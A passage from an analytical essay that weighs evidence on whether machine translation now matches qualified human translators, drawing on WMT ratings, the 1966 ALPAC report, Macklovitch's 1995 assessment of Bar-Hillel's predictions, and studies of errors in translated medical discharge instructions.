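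The results in the table call for caution because they may depend on who the raters were (last column). When the raters were professional translators or linguists, the human translation ranked first in five of six pairs, counting the two extra pairs. When they were crowd workers or university staff and students, it ranked first in only one of nine. The languages also differed between these groups, so the raters may not be the cause, but the pattern fits what Toral and colleagues found in 2018.

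Careless rating does not explain Gemini's lead over the human translation, at least in Serbian. A translation researcher with experience as a translator found that the official raters had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors, then rescored 40 of the Serbian documents. Gemini still came out clearly ahead, with fewer errors and a higher score. Unusually natural and idiomatic passages made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and roughly 3.5% in Gemini's.

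Speech was usually the hardest type of text to translate, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. From English to Russian, where machines took the top places, the best score was 77.0 on speech and 94.8 on fiction. The organisers had also deliberately made the test harder by using a program to predict how difficult texts were to translate and keeping the most difficult news, speech and social media. Even the top entry in a language pair often scored below 90 on a passage, although at least one entry scored above 90 on most passages.

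High scores on older tests are less impressive than they look. The AI company Cohere, in *North Small Translate* (2026), describes a widely used test built on WMT's 2024 texts as significantly easier than the 2026 one and mostly "solved" by the best systems.

### How good the human translations were

Beating a bad translation does not show that a machine matches an average qualified translator. The 2025 Russian reference may be a bad translation. Raters placed it about tenth, and two LLMs that judged 13 of the 15 references also gave it the lowest average score. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the professionals who produce WMT's references do not check them as thoroughly as they would a sworn translation or a published book.

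Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined WMT's expert ratings from 2022 to 2024. The human reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. The Chinese-English reference of 2023 was plainly weak. Raters marked errors in 87% of its passages, the highest share of any reference, and it ranked twelfth of 16 entries. The English-Spanish reference of 2024 had the lowest share, 19%, but still ranked only eighth of 15. Poor references therefore explain some of the cases in which machines outranked them, but probably not all.

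Bar-Hillel's standard allowed for a translator's ordinary mistakes, so agency work is arguably a fair comparison even when it contains errors. By that measure, the best machines of 2025 met his standard on WMT's texts in several large languages, including German, Czech and Ukrainian, but not in Icelandic, where human translations scored almost ten points higher.

### Literary translation and languages with little training text

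Fiction got the highest scores of any text type at WMT in 2025. Excluding Maasai, the best score on the English story was between 87 and 99 in each of the seven languages where a machine came first overall. These scores do not show that machines have mastered literary translation, because the story was two chapters by an amateur writer on a fan-fiction site, and the organisers had too few stories to select for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues add that raters who look for errors may give a high score to an error-free translation that loses the author's voice.

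Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, tested how much the rating method matters. They compared published human translations of literary passages in four language pairs with the output of nine systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The raters were students and professional translators. When students marked errors, they judged nearly 60% of the human translations to be no better than the machine's. But raters asked to pick the best and worst versions chose the human translation as the best 80% to 100% of the time. The LLMs' versions were more literal and less varied. The systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since, but the study gives good reason not to treat WMT's fiction scores as evidence of parity with literary translators.

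Results vary widely among languages with little training text. In Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, Gemini scored 94.9 and the human translator 92.6. The raters agreed closely (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 is perfect), so the result looks fairly reliable. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini scored 9.8 and the human translator 9.6, which means that raters found both translations nearly worthless. Systems often wrote Swahili instead, an unrelated language that many Maasai also speak. The four raters barely agreed (a correlation of 0.17), and a score below 10 for a human translation suggests that something went badly wrong with either the translation or the rating, so the similar scores are not evidence of parity.

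### The WMT ratings of 2026

The 2026 round of WMT makes it harder to compare machine output with human translation. In its plan, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to post-edit machine output when preparing references, and provided no human reference for many language pairs. LLM developers' models also had to be available by early July, so the results exclude newer models.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team that took part, analyses the released ratings for 16 language pairs. Human translation from scratch came first among 44 entries. The strongest machines included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and specialised systems such as TRIVE and Wayfinder. Post-edited translation came eighth, behind six machines, when the team averaged over passages, but second when it averaged over documents. Spoken texts cause much of this shift because each counts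 as a single passage, so they make up about 20% of the passages but 66% of the documents on which raters scored the team's own entry.

Unlike the human raters, the LLM judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) preferred human translations made by post-editing to those made from scratch, possibly because it penalises the freer choices that people make without a draft to edit. Other automatic measures make cruder errors. When Kanojia and colleagues used them to choose the best of several machine translations, the measures picked a text in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents, often fluent Russian instead of Kazakh. A careful comparison therefore still needs human raters.

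Human translation's first place in 2026 is weaker evidence than it seems, because only six of the 16 language pairs had human entries, so the overall averages cover different texts. The team's own entry, which raters scored alongside both people and machines, allows a rough correction. Human translators working from scratch beat that entry by 5.7 points on the passages they shared. In the six language pairs with human entries, the six strongest machines beat it by about 5.3 points on average, weighting each pair by its number of passages. That would put the translators only about half a point ahead of the machines, well within the margin of error. The same calculation on documents gives the translators a lead of about 2.5 points. Neither figure is precise, because the passages overlap only in part, and the best single machine may do better than the average of six.

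## Translation used without human correction

Fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) is machine translation that people can rely on without paying someone to correct it. American officials examined whether people could rely on machine output this way in a 1966 report, which Dreyfus treated as the final judgment on the translation boom.

### The ALPAC report

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC, 1966) took "machine translation" to mean producing useful text with no human translation or editing, and concluded that nobody had yet done this for general scientific writing. The Georgetown University project tried in 1962, after eight years of work, but resorted to post-editing. The edited translation cost more than an ordinary human translation and took slightly longer.

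ALPAC also cited a 1965 test of how well people could read the same Russian documents as raw machine output, post-edited machine output and human translation. In physics, comprehension was 29% lower with raw output than with human translation, and 13% lower with post-edited output. In the earth sciences, it was 25% lower with raw output and still 23% lower after post-editing. People also read both kinds of machine output more slowly than the human translation.

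Post-editing did not save much money either. The US Air Force's translation service spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words on post-edited machine output and $40 on translation by its own staff, but outside contractors charged $33. In an experiment the committee commissioned, post-editing took as long as translating from scratch.

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but it did not claim to have proved machine translation impossible. It wrote that nobody could rule out a sudden success, though it thought one "very unlikely", and it quoted Victor Yngve, an MIT researcher who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. The committee also saw no pressing need for machines, because human translators were meeting the demand.

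As Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC*, the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. It also left the public with the message that machine translation was hopeless. Few people in the United States had the money to work on it during those years, so the slow progress is weaker evidence for Dreyfus's forecast than it may seem.

### Calling in the bets in 1995

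At a symposium in 1995, the Canadian researcher Elliott Macklovitch treated Bar-Hillel's predictions as bets and proposed to settle them. His paper, *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (1996), first distinguished two readings of Bar-Hillel's argument about the pen.

On the narrow reading, a system is not fully automatic if even one word needs a human editor. Macklovitch considered the argument "logically impeccable" on this reading. But Bar-Hillel's own standard allows for occasional mistakes.

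On the broad reading, Bar-Hillel was predicting that machines would never reach human quality. Macklovitch found this stated outright in a 1962 article, where Bar-Hillel wrote that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. Later evidence can refute that prediction. In the same article, however, Bar-Hillel said that the field was unlikely to escape its impasse without "a radical change in the whole approach". Macklovitch thought statistical machine translation, then fairly new, was not such a change, because its goal was still a fully automatic translator. That now looks like a misjudgment, since neural systems and large language models (LLMs), like statistical systems, learn from existing text instead of following rules that people write.

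Given the state of machine translation in 1995, Macklovitch had good grounds for siding with Bar-Hillel. He knew of no study or estimate that put the machine share of the translation market above 5%, and he thought even that figure generous. Price could not explain the low share, because inexpensive programs for personal computers were already on sale. He argued that in most cases the raw output needed so much post-editing that it was not worth using.

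Macklovitch allowed two exceptions. One was work in a very narrow domain, such as the weather forecasts that Canada's METEO system translated. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, so most of the ambiguities of ordinary language never come up. The other was work for users who accepted lower quality, either to save money or because they would otherwise get no translation. He considered both relatively rare.

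### Who relies on uncorrected output now

The second exception has since become the normal case. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to company figures reported in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). If one person could check 5,000 words a day for 20 days a month, checking all of it would take ten million full-time workers. Almost all of this text must therefore go uncorrected, and most users could not correct it themselves. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97% of machine translation users are not language professionals.

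These numbers refute ALPAC's doubts about useful machine translation, but they don't show that the output meets Bar-Hillel's standard. Someone who wants to understand a sign or a web page may accept a translation that no qualified translator would submit.

People also rely on unchecked output when much more is at stake. Lee's *AA v SOSHD* (2026) describes a British immigration case that raised the question of how much weight to give a witness letter translated by ChatGPT. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post by The Professional Interpreter, collects worse cases, including the arrest of a man after a machine translated his innocent greeting as a threat. Its author has a professional interest in the subject, and the list cannot show how often such failures happen, but it shows that officials sometimes act on machine translations without checking them.

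As of July 2026, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a qualified human translator to review machine translations in health care if accuracy is essential, if the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, or if the language is complex or technical. When the health department proposed the rule in 2022, it said that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for actual use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*. Those studies predate the LLMs of 2025 and 2026.

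Other parts of the American government have instead moved toward machine translation, also without relying on new measurements of quality. In a July 2025 memo, the Justice Department encouraged federal agencies to use machine translation to save money, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. The memo applies only to federal agencies. It does not change the duties of bodies that receive federal funds, as the National Health Law Program points out in *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*.

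The European Union has in effect assumed that Bar-Hillel was wrong. *Council Regulation (EU) No 1260/2012* (2012) sets the language rules for a patent that covers many member states at once. For a transitional period, the applicant must supply one full translation of the patent, which should not be automated. The period can end early if experts find that high-quality machine translation is available in all the EU's official languages. Otherwise it ends after 12 years, the longest the Council of the European Union thought it could take to develop such translation. The rules took effect in June 2023, so the first expert evaluation is not due until 2029.

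The end of this period will not settle the bet, because the period expires whether or not machine translation is good enough. The present requirement does not show that machine translation is inadequate either. The translations have no legal force, and one of the Council's reasons for requiring human translation was to help train the European Patent Office's translation software. If a patent leads to a lawsuit, the owner must provide a full translation on request. The Council again said this translation should not be automated, but set no end date for that rule. Caution about legal liability could explain the rule just as well as evidence about quality could.

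### Mistakes that readers do not notice

Bar-Hillel called smooth but unreliable output low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise", and warned that its mistakes might lead people to do things they would not have done with a correct translation. He preferred output that left doubtful choices open for an editor. One system that ALPAC sampled did this, printing "onion/bow" in a list of plants because the Russian word can mean either. The result was painful to read, but it showed exactly where the translation was uncertain. Modern systems normally choose one word and don't mark the ambiguity.

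Even a low error rate matters in a document of ordinary length. Suppose that 5% of sentences contain a serious error and that the errors are independent. A 20-sentence document then has about a 64% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If 1% of sentences contain a serious error, the chance is still about 18%. To bring it down to 5%, the system could make a serious error in only about one sentence in 390.

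Xiao and colleagues tested whether readers notice such errors. They asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Visitors read each of her messages in Spanish and in English translation, then chose which of two pictures matched it. In one message, she said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched the picture of a decorated floor. The faulty translation began with "Write" instead, which suggested the picture of a wall of sticky notes.

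Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed the mistakes. Those who knew some Spanish noticed awkward wording but not changes of meaning, and those who knew none noticed neither. The last two groups chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. Only 36 visitors knew Spanish well. The researchers also selected the errors, so the test does not show how often machines make them. But it supports Bar-Hillel's view that the people who most need a translation are badly placed to judge it.

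Specialists who know both languages can find translation errors, but software so far has trouble finding them. *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, January 2026) tested the translation service DeepL on 310 German radiology reports, which it translated into English. Eight radiologists checked the translations and rated them good or excellent in 65% of reviews and poor or unusable in 11%. In one case, DeepL mistranslated "Mehrsklerosierung", which means increased hardening of bone, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system.

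The researchers then tried several automatic checks, including two LLMs, on the 30 reports that all eight radiologists had read. None did reliably better than chance at identifying the translations that needed review. Thirty reports is a small sample, and the radiologists agreed poorly on ratings, though they tended to correct the same passages. The study also had no human translations to compare with DeepL's, and Bar-Hillel's standard requires that comparison.

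### Serious errors by machines and professionals

In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) compared machine and professional translations of 34 sets of instructions that a Seattle children's hospital had given to families. They divided the instructions into 148 short sections and had both a Microsoft neural system and professional translators translate them into four languages. Other professional translators scored the results without knowing which were machine translations. The table gives the share of sections, and of whole documents, with an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

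| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Documents, machine | Documents, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The machine translations were unsafe to use alone in three of the four languages. One changed an instruction to check the position of a child's feeding tube into an instruction to check a "test tube". The professional translators also had high error rates. More than half of their Chinese documents contained an error that could affect care, so a standard of no serious errors would have ruled out the human translators too.

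In Spanish, the machine and professional translations each had serious errors in 10 of the 148 sections. The machine's errors were in eight documents and the professionals' were in four, a difference that could be due to chance. If errors were independent and all documents were equally long, ten sections with errors would be spread across about nine documents. Real errors may cluster more than that, especially human ones. If they do, the 64% in the example above is somewhat too high.

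The hospital had chosen a conventional neural system partly because its staff feared that an LLM would invent content. The evidence on LLMs is more encouraging but more limited. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate 100 real sets of instructions into Spanish. Two doctors and two medical interpreters reviewed the translations. They questioned only one, over the word for "concussion", and it was accepted on a second look. With no unacceptable translations in a sample of 100, the true rate is probably below about 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), but it may not be zero. The study covered one hospital and one language, and had no human translations for comparison.

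Results for other languages are less reassuring, though they come from older models. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested public tools from September 2024 in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found five potentially harmful errors in translations by Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate and none in ChatGPT-4's, but the test used only four short texts. The paper also cites a finding that only 8% of American patients who prefer a language other than English receive discharge instructions in it. Most of the rest would otherwise get no translation, so a hospital could reasonably use a machine translation that was worse than a professional's.

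The American rule on review does not depend on how a machine compares with a professional. A hospital must have a qualified translator check Spanish instructions translated by a machine, even if the machine makes serious errors no more often than qualified translators do, but it may hand out a qualified translator's work without a second check.
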